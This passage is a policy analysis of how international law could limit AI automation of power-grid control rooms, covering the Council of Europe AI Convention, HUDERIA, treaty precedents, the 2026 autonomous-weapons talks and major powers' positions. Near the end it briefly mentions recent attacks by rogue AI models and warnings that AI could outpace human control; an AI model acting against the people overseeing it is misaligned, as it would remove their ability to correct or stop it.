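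CDNET also continues work on HUDERIA, a method for assessing an AI system's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) divides an assessment into four parts. Assessors gather information about the system and the setting where it will operate, consult the people it may affect, judge how severe, likely and reversible each harm would be, and plan how to avoid or reduce the harm. If the first part shows that the risks outweigh the benefits, they can recommend not using AI.

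HUDERIA deals only briefly with critical infrastructure. One of its questions is whether an AI system is replacing people or technology that serve as critical infrastructure, and what outages or disruption the replacement might cause. For a grid, this question covers the period in which the AI takes over the control room, but not the danger that ten years later nobody will remember how to run the network without it. Another question, on whether operators have enough training to intervene when the system fails, is more relevant to that danger.

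HUDERIA's guidance on human oversight is more detailed. Like the Convention's commentary, it mentions built-in constraints and overseers with competence, training and authority. But the commentary accepts human review either before or after a decision takes effect, while HUDERIA suggests that a system should allow for both. A company that followed HUDERIA would therefore have to let engineers review decisions before they took effect, not only the next morning. The Council of Europe also warns of "illusory" oversight, in which people nominally supervise a system but rely too heavily on its output.

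One list in the Council of Europe's HUDERIA gives eight areas of concern, including physical integrity and health, for public infrastructure such as energy management. For energy management by private companies, it gives only equality and non-discrimination, although a blackout is just as dangerous when a private company causes it. The list is illustrative, so assessors may add what is missing, but a company that wanted a short assessment could use it unchanged.

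HUDERIA creates no legal duties. The Council of Europe states that it is not mandatory, does not set minimum standards and is not meant to help interpret the Convention. That last restriction makes it weaker than a recommendation by the Conference would be.

CDNET could still add guidance on infrastructure. Its tasks include producing recommendations on roles and responsibilities by the end of 2026 and procurement guidelines by the end of 2027. The procurement guidelines could help a publicly owned grid operator, which could refuse to buy an AI system unless engineers had an independent way to disconnect it. But the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026), from CDNET's first meeting in April, does not list critical infrastructure among the areas of particular interest, which include quantum technologies, AI companions, robotics and autonomous tools. The European Trade Union Confederation,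 which might want to raise the issue of control-room staffing, attends as an observer without a vote.

### Amending the Convention

The Committee of Ministers, the Conference of the Parties or any Party may propose an amendment under Article 28. If the proposal comes from a Party or the Committee of Ministers, the Conference gives its opinion. The Committee of Ministers then decides whether to approve the amendment. An approved amendment enters into force on the thirtieth day after all Parties have accepted it, so a single Party can block it by not replying.

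According to the Council of Europe, the drafters intended the Convention's amendment procedure mainly for minor procedural and technical changes. A duty to keep engineers in control rooms would be a major, substantive change.

An amendment would be easiest to pass soon after the Convention enters into force, when as few as five Parties would have to accept it. But the Committee of Ministers would have to approve it first, and the Committee represents all 46 member states, most of which would not yet be Parties. An early amendment could also discourage other governments from joining, because they would have to accept the infrastructure rule along with the rest of the Convention.

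### Adding a protocol

The drafters expected governments to make major changes through amending protocols, which rewrite the original treaty and so usually need the agreement of all the Parties. An additional protocol leaves the treaty as it is and creates further duties for the states that want them. It would suit an automation limit better, because willing governments could adopt it without the consent of reluctant ones.

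The Convention has no article on additional protocols, but its preamble says that "further instruments" may supplement it, and Article 23 tasks the Conference with considering such additions. The Committee of Ministers could adopt a protocol before the Conference exists. The first protocol to the Council of Europe's Cybercrime Convention opened for signature in January 2003, 17 months before the convention entered into force. CDNET may propose new standards, but a protocol is not among the tasks it must complete by the end of 2027.

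A protocol could close several gaps in the Convention by requiring each Party to apply the limit to every grid operator, public or private, and by preventing Parties from using the national security exemption for civilian control rooms. It would also need to cover conventional software, which the Convention leaves out. It could not easily cover defence, which the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes from the organisation's work.

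States can normally ratify a protocol only if they have joined the main treaty. For states such as China and India to join, Article 31 requires the consent of all existing Parties and a two-thirds majority in the Committee of Ministers that includes every Party entitled to sit on it. One Party could therefore exclude a country that wanted to accept limits on automation. Such a rule need not keep membership small in practice, since the Cybercrime Convention also requires unanimous consent and by early 2025 had more than 30 Parties from outside the Council of Europe.

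### Whether infrastructure fits the Convention's purpose

Opponents of a protocol could argue that it would exceed the Convention's purpose. According to the Council of Europe, the treaty is limited to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is not meant to regulate AI technologies as such, and it does not "expressly regulate the economic and market aspects" of AI. A rule requiring two engineers in every control room would raise companies' costs and would normally belong in electricity or labour law. Opponents could add that if the danger of a blackout justified such a rule, similar reasoning would justify staffing rules for dams, chemical plants and many other businesses.

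Supporters could answer that a protocol would protect the right to life. The European Court of Human Rights already requires states to regulate dangerous activities, whoever runs them, and a long blackout can kill people. The Council of Europe also accepts in HUDERIA that disruption to essential services can directly affect human rights, which supports a duty to keep those services running. The Convention's preamble encourages states to consider wider risks, including those to health and employment, but this is too weak to justify a new duty by itself. Supporters could also point out that many human rights rules, such as data protection law, impose costs on companies without being economic regulation.

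The right to life would justify reserving posts for people only if that made the grid safer. Protecting democracy may be a better reason to reserve them. Whoever controlled a fully automated grid could cut off a parliament, a broadcaster or a region that had voted for the opposition, and there would be no engineers to refuse the order. Article 5 already requires Parties to adopt measures that seek to ensure AI systems are not used to undermine democratic institutions. This argument is clearly within the Convention's purpose, and it does not depend on people making fewer mistakes than machines. But governments would have to guard against abuse by themselves or their successors, and some may be unwilling to do so.

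Even if a protocol exceeded the Convention's purpose, governments could adopt the same rules in a separate treaty. The Council of Europe's statute allows agreements on economic, social and scientific matters as well as human rights. For example, the organisation opened a treaty on safety at football matches for signature in 2016. States could then accept limits on automating infrastructure without first ratifying the AI Convention, but they would have to set up separate arrangements for meetings and reports.

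A narrow protocol would be easier to defend than the whole specimen clause. Decisions about who loses electricity are clearly connected to people's rights, and so is the authority to disconnect a dangerous system. A requirement to employ enough engineers to run the network for 14 days without AI looks more like industrial regulation, although the authority to disconnect would be of little use without those engineers.

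### The record of earlier protocols

The Council of Europe has used protocols to extend two other technology treaties, which have four protocols between them. Convention 108, opened for signature in 1981, protects personal data, and the Cybercrime Convention, opened in 2001, helps states investigate and prosecute computer crime.

| Treaty | Opened for signature | Entered into force | Ratifications needed | Parties or ratifications by early 2025 |
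|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention 108 | 28 January 1981 | 1 October 1985 | 5 | 55 |
| Additional protocol on supervisory authorities and data transfers | 8 November 2001 | 1 July 2004 | 5 | More than 40 |
| Amending protocol to modernise Convention 108 | 10 October 2018 | Not by early 2025 | All Parties, or 38 after October 2023 | More than 30 |
| Cybercrime Convention | 23 November 2001 | 1 July 2004 | 5 | Nearly 80 |
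| First protocol, on racist and xenophobic material | 28 January 2003 | 1 March 2006 | 5 | About 35 |
| Second protocol, on electronic evidence | 12 May 2022 | Not by early 2025 | 5 | 2 |

The 2001 protocol to Convention 108 is the most encouraging precedent. It required states to set up independent data protection authorities and restricted transfers of data to countries with inadequate protection. The protocol entered into force in under three years, and most Parties to Convention 108 eventually ratified it. However, many of them already had similar duties under EU law, which would not be the case for a new limit on automation.

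The first protocol to the Cybercrime Convention is a closer parallel to human oversight. Negotiators of the main treaty could not agree to make racist propaganda online a crime, because some governments, including the United States, objected on free speech grounds. Supporters put the rule into a protocol instead. About three years after the protocol opened for signature, it became binding on the first states to ratify it. But nearly two decades later, fewer than half of the Cybercrime Convention's Parties had joined, and the United States was not among them. A protocol on automation could likewise bind the governments that already favoured a limit but not those that opposed one.

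A protocol that needs only a few ratifications can still be slow to enter into force. The second cybercrime protocol, which helps investigators obtain electronic evidence held in other countries, also needs only five. More than 40 states had signed it by early 2025, but only Serbia and Japan had ratified it. Governments may have to change their criminal procedure before they can comply. An infrastructure protocol could require even more preparation, since grid companies might have to recruit and train engineers.

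The 2018 modernisation of Convention 108 shows the disadvantage of an amending protocol. It initially needed ratification by every Party. After five years, 38 ratifications were enough to bring it into force among the states that had accepted it, but it had not reached that number by early 2025. Many of the states that had ratified it were EU members, which already had to apply similar rules under EU law.

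The delay also affected Article 9 of the modernised treaty, which restricts solely automated decisions but allows a law to authorise exceptions if it includes suitable safeguards. Stoyanova points out that the AI Convention contains no similar provision. The Council of Europe had written a binding rule on human involvement in automated decisions, but more than six years later the treaty still needed ratifications.

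These dates suggest that an infrastructure protocol would take years even if governments supported it. Suppose CDNET began drafting in January 2028, after its current terms of reference expire, and finished in two years, about as long as the AI Convention took to negotiate. If states then ratified the protocol as quickly as they did the 2001 data protection protocol, it would enter into force in about September 2032, provided that the AI Convention was already in force. By then, a company that had automated its control room in 2027 might not have trained new engineers for five years, so the protocol would have to give it time to rebuild its workforce.

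## How non-binding texts have become binding law

Making the UN, OECD and G7 texts on AI binding would take more than adding a protocol to the Council of Europe's Convention, which is already a treaty. Governments have turned some earlier non-binding texts of the same kinds into treaties, and enforced others so firmly that the lack of a treaty hardly mattered. Other attempts have failed. The closest current parallel, an attempt to make human control of autonomous weapons a legal duty, produced only an agreement to keep talking in November 2026.

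### General Assembly resolutions on space, fishing and cloning

In December 1963 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of principles on outer space, under which no state could claim the Moon or any other part of space as its territory. The United States and the Soviet Union were then the only countries able to launch satellites. Each feared that the other would win the space race and claim territory or put nuclear weapons into orbit. In May 1966 President Johnson proposed a treaty, and the Soviet Union offered its own draft within weeks. The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in January 1967 and entered into force that October. It made most of the 1963 principles binding and added a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Parties may visit one another's stations on the Moon, but they have no right to inspect satellites, so the two powers had to rely on their own radar and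 intelligence to check for violations.

The Soviet Union wanted the declaration to reserve space activities for states, while the United States wanted to admit private companies. They agreed that companies could operate in space under the "authorization and continuing supervision" of a state, and the treaty repeats this rule. The proposal to reserve space activities for states thus became a duty for states to supervise the companies that carried them out. Governments that proposed reserving control-room decisions for engineers would probably face pressure to accept a similar compromise on automation.

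The Assembly has also changed conduct without a new global treaty. In the late 1980s, fishing fleets mainly from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan used driftnets up to about 50 kilometres long to catch squid and tuna in the Pacific. The nets also killed dolphins, seabirds and turtles. South Pacific governments feared for their tuna stocks, and the United States feared for its salmon and for marine mammals. In December 1989 the Assembly recommended a moratorium on large driftnets on the high seas by mid-1992, with exceptions for regions that had effective conservation measures. Two years later it dropped the exceptions and called for a complete moratorium by the end of 1992.

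Most of the large fleets stopped, although some boats in the Mediterranean continued for years. Air and sea patrols could detect boats that were still using the nets. A US law of November 1992 also allowed the government to close its ports to offenders' vessels and ban imports of fish from their countries. Similar sanctions would be harder to apply to a power grid, since most grid companies sell little or nothing to distant countries.

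A dispute over scope can prevent a treaty, as happened with human cloning. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a worldwide ban on cloning to produce babies, a practice almost no government defended. The United States, Costa Rica and others also wanted to ban the cloning of embryos for medical research, but Britain and several other countries supported such research. In November 2003 a UN General Assembly committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone the matter. The Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration in March 2005, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It called on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and the protection of human life, so supporters of research cloning could argue that their work was compatible. The declaration set up no system for checking compliance, and no UN treaty followed.

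The narrower ban became law in part of Europe in 2001, when the Council of Europe's 1998 protocol against cloning human beings entered into force for the states that had ratified it. Supporters of an automation limit could make the same mistake as supporters of the wider cloning ban. If they insisted on reserving every control-room post for people, they might lose a rule on rationing that many governments would have accepted.

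### The OECD and foreign bribery

The OECD's work on bribery began with American complaints about unfair competition. In 1977 the United States made it a crime for its companies to bribe foreign officials, after hundreds of companies had admitted to questionable payments. Other exporting countries had no such law, and some let companies deduct foreign bribes from taxable income. American companies said they were losing contracts, and in 1988 Congress asked the president to seek an agreement through the OECD.

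In May 1994 the OECD recommended that its members take effective measures against the bribery of foreign officials, but it let them choose which measures. In 1996 it recommended that they end tax deductions for these bribes. France and Germany then pressed for a treaty, so that all the competitors would accept the duty at the same time. The United States worried that negotiations would cause delay, and the governments set a deadline of the end of 1997. They signed the Anti-Bribery Convention on 17 December 1997, and it entered into force in February 1999, less than five years after the first recommendation.

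The conditions for the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention's entry into force reflected concern about competition. Five of the ten largest exporters had to ratify it, and together they had to account for at least 60% of the ten countries' exports. The Council of Europe's AI Convention, by contrast, could enter into force after ratification by five small countries that have no large AI developers.

Each Party to the Anti-Bribery Convention must make foreign bribery a crime. Because bribery is secret, the Parties check one another's laws and prosecutions instead of trying to count bribes. Examiners from other countries visit and question officials, lawyers and companies. A working group of all the Parties publishes a report that the country under review cannot veto.

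These reviews have had mixed results. In December 2006 Britain dropped an investigation into the arms company BAE Systems' dealings with Saudi Arabia, citing national security. The working group could not reopen the case, but it repeatedly criticised Britain's outdated law, and Parliament replaced that law in 2010. Many other Parties had not punished anyone for foreign bribery by the early 2020s. In the United States, the treaty's main sponsor, President Trump paused enforcement of the 1977 law in February 2025, and officials resumed it in June under narrower guidelines. The United States nevertheless remained a Party with a legal duty to punish bribery, which a recommendation alone would not have imposed.

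The OECD AI Principles could develop in the same way, first into a more specific recommendation on grids and then into a treaty. But grid companies have less reason to demand a treaty than American exporters had. Each company usually has a monopoly in its own territory, so a company that keeps its engineers does not lose customers to an automated grid abroad. AI developers might have a stronger motive. If one country required its developers to build manual controls into their products, they might lose sales to cheaper foreign rivals and ask their government to seek the same rule in other countries.

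### The G7 and money laundering

G7 leaders created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at their Paris summit in July 1989, mainly to stop drug traffickers from moving their profits through banks. In April 1990 it issued forty recommendations, including that governments make money laundering a crime and that banks identify their customers and look out for suspicious transactions. After the attacks of September 2001, the FATF added recommendations on the financing of terrorism.

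The recommendations are not a treaty, but governments have written them into national laws that bind banks. Assessors from other countries visit each member and grade both its laws and how well they work. Regional bodies do the same elsewhere, and more than 200 countries and territories have now committed to the standards.

Countries that fail to meet FATF standards can suffer financially. In June 2000 the FATF published a list of 15 places that it considered uncooperative, including Russia, Israel, the Philippines and the Cayman Islands, and asked banks to take special care with business from them. The Philippines passed its first law against money laundering in September 2001, under threat of further measures. Such lists are effective because few countries can do without foreign banks. They are also coercive, since many of the countries on them had no part in writing the standards. It is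 disputed whether the system has reduced crime or only produced more laws and paperwork.

Unlike the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the G7's AI code relies on developers to report on themselves. To follow the FATF's example, the G7 would have to set standards for governments and send engineers to inspect control rooms.

It would also need a penalty. Neighbouring countries could make a connection to their power network conditional on adequate staffing. Ukraine and Moldova had to work towards technical standards for years before network operators in continental Europe connected them in March 2022. Operators could also require that engineers be able to run the network without AI. But cutting off a neighbour that stopped complying could make both networks less reliable, and the threat would not work on an island with no power lines abroad.

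### Human control in the talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. In 2023 they asked an expert group to formulate by consensus the "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026), which allowed the group to draft rules without deciding whether they would be binding. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that Russia and the United States oppose new binding rules because they consider existing law sufficient. Supporters of binding rules reply that existing law places duties on states and individuals but not on machines, which may leave nobody accountable for what a machine does.

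The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its draft of 18 December 2025, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" so that the use of these weapons complied with international law, but it did not require a person to approve each attack. Under the draft, states "should" limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon could carry out by itself. They should also ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its mission without human intervention, and that either people could deactivate it in time or it could deactivate or destroy itself. An automatic device could therefore take the place of a person operating a switch, as it could under the OECD's clause on overriding AI.

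A rule for power grids could use the same technique. It might let an AI system disconnect up to a set amount of demand in one region for 15 minutes, after which an engineer would have to renew its authority. The system could still act in an emergency, but only a person could allow a long or widespread blackout. Such a rule would combine an oversight duty with an automation limit and would be easier to check than a general call for "meaningful" control.

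According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, the chair had moved the passage on human control from the section on existing law to the one on duties specific to these weapons. This made it easier to read human control as a new duty, which several governments wanted to avoid.

### How the experts weakened the draft

The experts held their last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. By then the chair had proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one of the debates, shows why the word order mattered. Israel supported the change because the old phrase could suggest that a person must control the weapon continuously. Britain also supported it, arguing that human mechanisms were only one part of the controls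 a state might need. Greece and Canada preferred the old wording but would accept the new one under certain conditions.

Singapore's delegate objected to a proposal that people should keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation, saying that an air defence system may have only seconds to respond to a missile, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. The same objection applies to protective relays on a power grid. The International Committee of the Red Cross argued that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily the weapon itself. It regarded limits on targets, time and area as a minimum, whereas Canada did not think the measures were all required together.

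On the final day, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours privately revising the text, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). They removed a provision for people to review AI-identified targets before an attack, and another requiring weapons to operate predictably and reliably. The newspaper relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, and neither government responded to its questions.

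The group adopted its report by consensus that day. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, later called the agreed elements "a monumental result", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, which is also an automatic transcript. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, but still considered the text a solid basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reached a similar conclusion.

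States agreed on the wording but differed seriously over what it meant. Before the text was adopted without a vote, Turkey said for the record that "control and human judgement" created no new legal standard and did not require constant human control, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia told the later meeting that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. A treaty clause on human oversight of power grids could win unanimous support in the same way, by leaving each government free to decide that its existing arrangements were sufficient.

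### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's 128 Parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, according to its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the CCW takes decisions by consensus, so one opponent could block the proposal.

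*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed over the last two days. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which supports a treaty. He writes that the seven countries' supporters began with a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, its main parts were in square brackets. On Friday afternoon, a new text mentioned a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. During the night, the protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".

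At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft text called for the Parties to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia still objected. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The Parties agreed to elaborate an instrument by 2028 without deciding whether it would be binding. Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States kept a veto over binding rules. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that the conference's Swiss chair called the result a significant achievement, while a diplomat from a country that wanted new law said it "could have been much worse".

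Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that governments should be ready to consider talks outside the CCW. After the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1996, Canada led separate negotiations that produced a ban in December 1997. Most states joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave because they felt threatened by Russia. A separate treaty on automating power grids would also avoid a veto, but governments might leave it if they thought it put them at a disadvantage.

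### Conditions that may explain the results

| Case | Conduct | How others could check | Main supporters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer space | Claiming territory; putting nuclear weapons in orbit | Radar and intelligence; visits on the Moon | United States and Soviet Union | Treaty in 1967 |
| Driftnets | Using long nets on the high seas | Patrol ships and aircraft | United States and South Pacific states | Most large fleets stopped; no global treaty |
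| Human cloning | Either all cloning or only cloning to produce babies | No agreed method | France and Germany for a narrow ban; United States and Costa Rica for a wide one | Non-binding declaration in 2005 |
| Foreign bribery | Paying foreign officials for business | Reviews of laws and prosecutions | United States | Treaty in 1997 |
| Money laundering | Many duties for governments and banks | Visits, grades and public lists | G7 | National laws; no FATF treaty |
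| Autonomous weapons | Attacks without enough human control | No agreed method | About 100 states, against the United States and Russia | Talks until 2028 |

A powerful sponsor seems to help, but it is not enough. The United States supported every successful rule in the table, but also the broad ban on cloning, which failed. Powerful opponents may matter as much. The two states with the most to give up in outer space both wanted the rule, whereas some of the states with the most to give up on autonomous weapons oppose one, and any of them can block agreement because it requires consensus.

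Most of the cases also involved a narrow type of conduct. It was clear what it meant to stop using a long driftnet, whereas governments still disagree about how much human control a weapon needs. Money laundering is the main exception, because the FATF covers a wide range of conduct and keeps adding to it. A permanent organisation interpreted the FATF's standards, and financial pressure backed them.

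The successful cases all have some way of finding out whether others are complying, even if it is imperfect. Compliance itself does not have to be visible from outside. Bribery is at least as well hidden as the software in a weapon, but governments found something else to examine.

These comparisons suggest conditions for success but do not prove them. Six chosen cases are too few to separate the effect of a sponsor from that of a narrow rule. Well-known successes are also easier to find than the many recommendations that governments ignored, and powerful states may sponsor rules that would have succeeded anyway. Four of the cases date mainly from 1989 to 2005, when the United States had unusual influence over other countries, so the same methods may work less well now.

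A limit on automating infrastructure could meet the condition that the regulated conduct be narrow if it covered only a few decisions, such as who loses power in a shortage and how to restart a network. A ban on "excessive automation" would invite the same dispute that "human control" has caused in Geneva. Checking compliance would be harder than spotting a driftnet, because foreign governments cannot see whether people or software make the decisions inside a control room. But a grid stays in one place and has a known operator, so visiting inspectors could examine it more easily than a secret payment or a weapon in battle.

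An international limit on automating power grids most clearly lacks a sponsor among the major powers. Cross-border blackouts could give one of them a reason to sponsor it, since a country with well-staffed control rooms can still lose power because of a failure in its neighbour's network.

A limit on automating critical infrastructure may be easier to agree on now than later. The two superpowers gave up relatively little when they banned nuclear weapons in orbit because neither had come to depend on them, whereas the driftnet moratorium ended an existing industry. AI is still new to grid control rooms, so governments that agreed on a limit soon would mostly be giving up future savings rather than having to rebuild a lost workforce.

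## Which governments would accept a binding rule

An international limit on automating power grids would need a government to propose it and several major powers to accept it. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI, but he did not apply this to infrastructure. President Trump had rejected global regulation of AI on 19 November. China and the EU both support human control in principle, but they disagree with the United States, and partly with each other, about who should write the rules.

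### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia, in 2027. Burnham was already offering the country as an honest broker for a global AI agreement in September 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. By November the proposal had a name, the Manchester Compact, and four aims, which appear in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

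- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

None of the four aims reserves any task for people. The first, human oversight, would rule out a grid with nobody watching it but might allow one with a single remote supervisor. The second and third mostly concern institutional oversight of developers, so they would barely affect a grid company that buys its AI.

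Burnham wants "urgent international agreement" but has not said whether the compact would be a treaty. The choice of the G20 suggests a political commitment, because the group cannot make law for its members.

The announcement mentions energy and water only in connection with a separate British bill on cyber security, which would toughen security rules for essential services and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Such a law could help keep intruders out of a grid's control system, but would not govern an AI system the grid company installed itself. Burnham is mainly worried about AI that improves itself without human direction. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations"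 and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems. These limitations would be a good reason to keep engineers who can run a grid without AI, although Burnham did not draw this conclusion.

The British government intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the G20 talks stalled, Britain could end up with neither an international agreement nor a domestic law. It could support a binding text sooner by ratifying the Council of Europe's AI convention, which it had signed but not ratified by late October 2026.

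Britain has also been cautious about international AI texts. In February 2025, under Burnham's predecessor, Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Britain considered the text too vague about global governance and too weak on national security. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published by the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can lead on preventing a loss of control over AI, but only if the United States and China take part.

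### The United States and the Carolina Principles

Trump set out the American position on 19 November 2026, at a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China. Reports differ on his wording. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that he objected to "robust" regulation, while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes "any form of globalist regulation". Only the first objection would also apply to strict national laws, but either suggests that he would be unlikely to accept a treaty with international inspectors. Trump accepted that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management, but has repeatedly warned that global governance could hold the United States back in its race with China.

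American officials have taken the same position at the United Nations. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel.

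The United States has had more success in the G20, which it chaired in 2026. Before a meeting of ministers in North Carolina, a White House official said the United States would ask members not to create new bodies to govern AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. On 2 September every member, including China and Russia, endorsed the non-binding Carolina Principles (The Star, 2026, *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*). The Star also says the Principles urge governments to avoid new AI regulators, but they contain no such clause, so the United States may have got less than it asked for. G20 leaders were due to adopt the Principles formally in December, just before Britain took over the presidency.

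The G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) call on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies. Under the principles, governments should apply existing rules for each sector where appropriate and write new ones only to fill gaps. They should also consider what their citizens lose when a technology arrives late.

A government could put some limits on grid automation in its electricity law and have its energy regulator enforce them. It could defend these limits by arguing that they require no new AI authority and that they fill a gap in existing law, because lawmakers never expected a grid company to lose the ability to run its own network.

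But the G20 also prefers "performance-based and outcome-oriented standards", and a rule fixing the number of engineers on each shift fits that preference poorly. A rule requiring a company to show twice a year that it can run the network without AI fits better, because it tests a result and lets the company choose its staffing. Even this rule might not last, because the Principles encourage governments to update requirements that no longer suit the technology in use, and a company whose AI had worked well for ten years would surely ask governments to drop the test.

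### China's proposals and its domestic guidance

China's president, Xi Jinping, called for AI to remain under human control at the same talks in Shenzhen, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Unlike the United States, China wants international bodies to have a larger role. In July 2025 it published an action plan for global AI governance and proposed a world AI co-operation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. At the G20 meeting in September 2026, China's vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, supported the UN as the main channel for setting AI standards and cited Xi's call for a broadly supported global governance framework, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026).

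China might still refuse to let foreign inspectors into its control rooms. It has endorsed the Carolina Principles' language on sovereignty, and a framework with "broad support" could consist entirely of recommendations.

China's guidance for its own organisations is more specific. In 2021, a government expert committee issued ethical norms stating that people should be able to stop an AI system at any time. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national cyber security standards committee published in September 2024, advises users in key sectors, including critical information infrastructure, not to rely completely on AI for decisions. It also advises them to be able to switch quickly to manual or traditional methods after an accident. This advice is closer to the specimen clause's requirement to keep a grid running without AI than anything in the Convention, the UN resolutions or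 the G7 Code. But the framework is voluntary, and it does not specify how many people an operator should keep or how often they should practise.

China is meanwhile promoting AI in its energy industry. In September 2025 its energy authorities set a target of having at least five specialised AI models in wide use by 2027 in sectors including power grids and coal. The two policies are compatible as long as operators maintain their manual fallback. China could therefore accept a requirement to keep that fallback more easily than a limit on what the AI may do.

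### Human control of nuclear weapons

In Lima on 16 November 2024, President Biden of the United States and President Xi of China affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had never said this before, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024), and Biden's national security adviser called it an important first step.

The statement was not a formal agreement, as Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out. Even so, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) credits it with reducing fears that major nuclear powers might automate launch decisions.

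Little followed for more than a year. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI only as a general area of co-operation. In May 2026 the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reported that there had been no further talks on AI since, and urged Trump to reaffirm human control of nuclear weapons. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel to discuss AI incidents and planned a dialogue on AI for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

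The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November that the two had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Using a nuclear weapon is a major military action, so the new understanding seems to include the old one, but it is vaguer. A general who approves whatever a machine recommends is "involved" in the decision but may not control it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice.

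The nuclear statement shows that rivals can agree on a reserved function even while they compete over AI. It was easy to accept because neither leader wanted to hand the decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine, each country is safer if the other keeps the promise, and neither had to admit inspectors. Leaders could make an equally short statement that people will decide who loses electricity in a shortage. But a country has less reason to care whether its rival keeps that promise, since a blackout in China would not normally endanger anyone in the United States. Neighbours that share power lines have more reason to care.

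### The European Union

The EU has gone furthest towards accepting a binding text. It ratified the Convention in May 2026, but two months later it postponed the AI Act's human oversight duties to December 2027. If the Convention enters into force before then, it will bind the EU while the part of EU law that would regulate an AI-run grid does not yet apply.

Ratification required relatively little of the EU, because it had already passed the Act, which it intends to use to implement the Convention. Ratification is therefore weak evidence that the EU would accept a rule that goes beyond the Act, such as an automation limit.

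The EU wants more co-operation on safety. After endorsing the Carolina Principles, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner responsible for technology, told Bloomberg that governments should work together to prepare for risks such as the recent attacks by rogue AI models. In the same interview, which The Star republished, she conceded that it is not easy for so many countries to agree about AI.

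### India and Brazil

India's government published guidelines on AI governance in November 2025. Their principles include human oversight but also "innovation over restraint", and the government saw no need for a separate AI law at that stage. When India hosted a global AI summit in February 2026, Prime Minister Narendra Modi listed national sovereignty among the foundations of AI policy. A treaty that set staffing rules for Indian grid companies' control rooms would be hard to reconcile with these positions, unless India could decide for itself how to comply.

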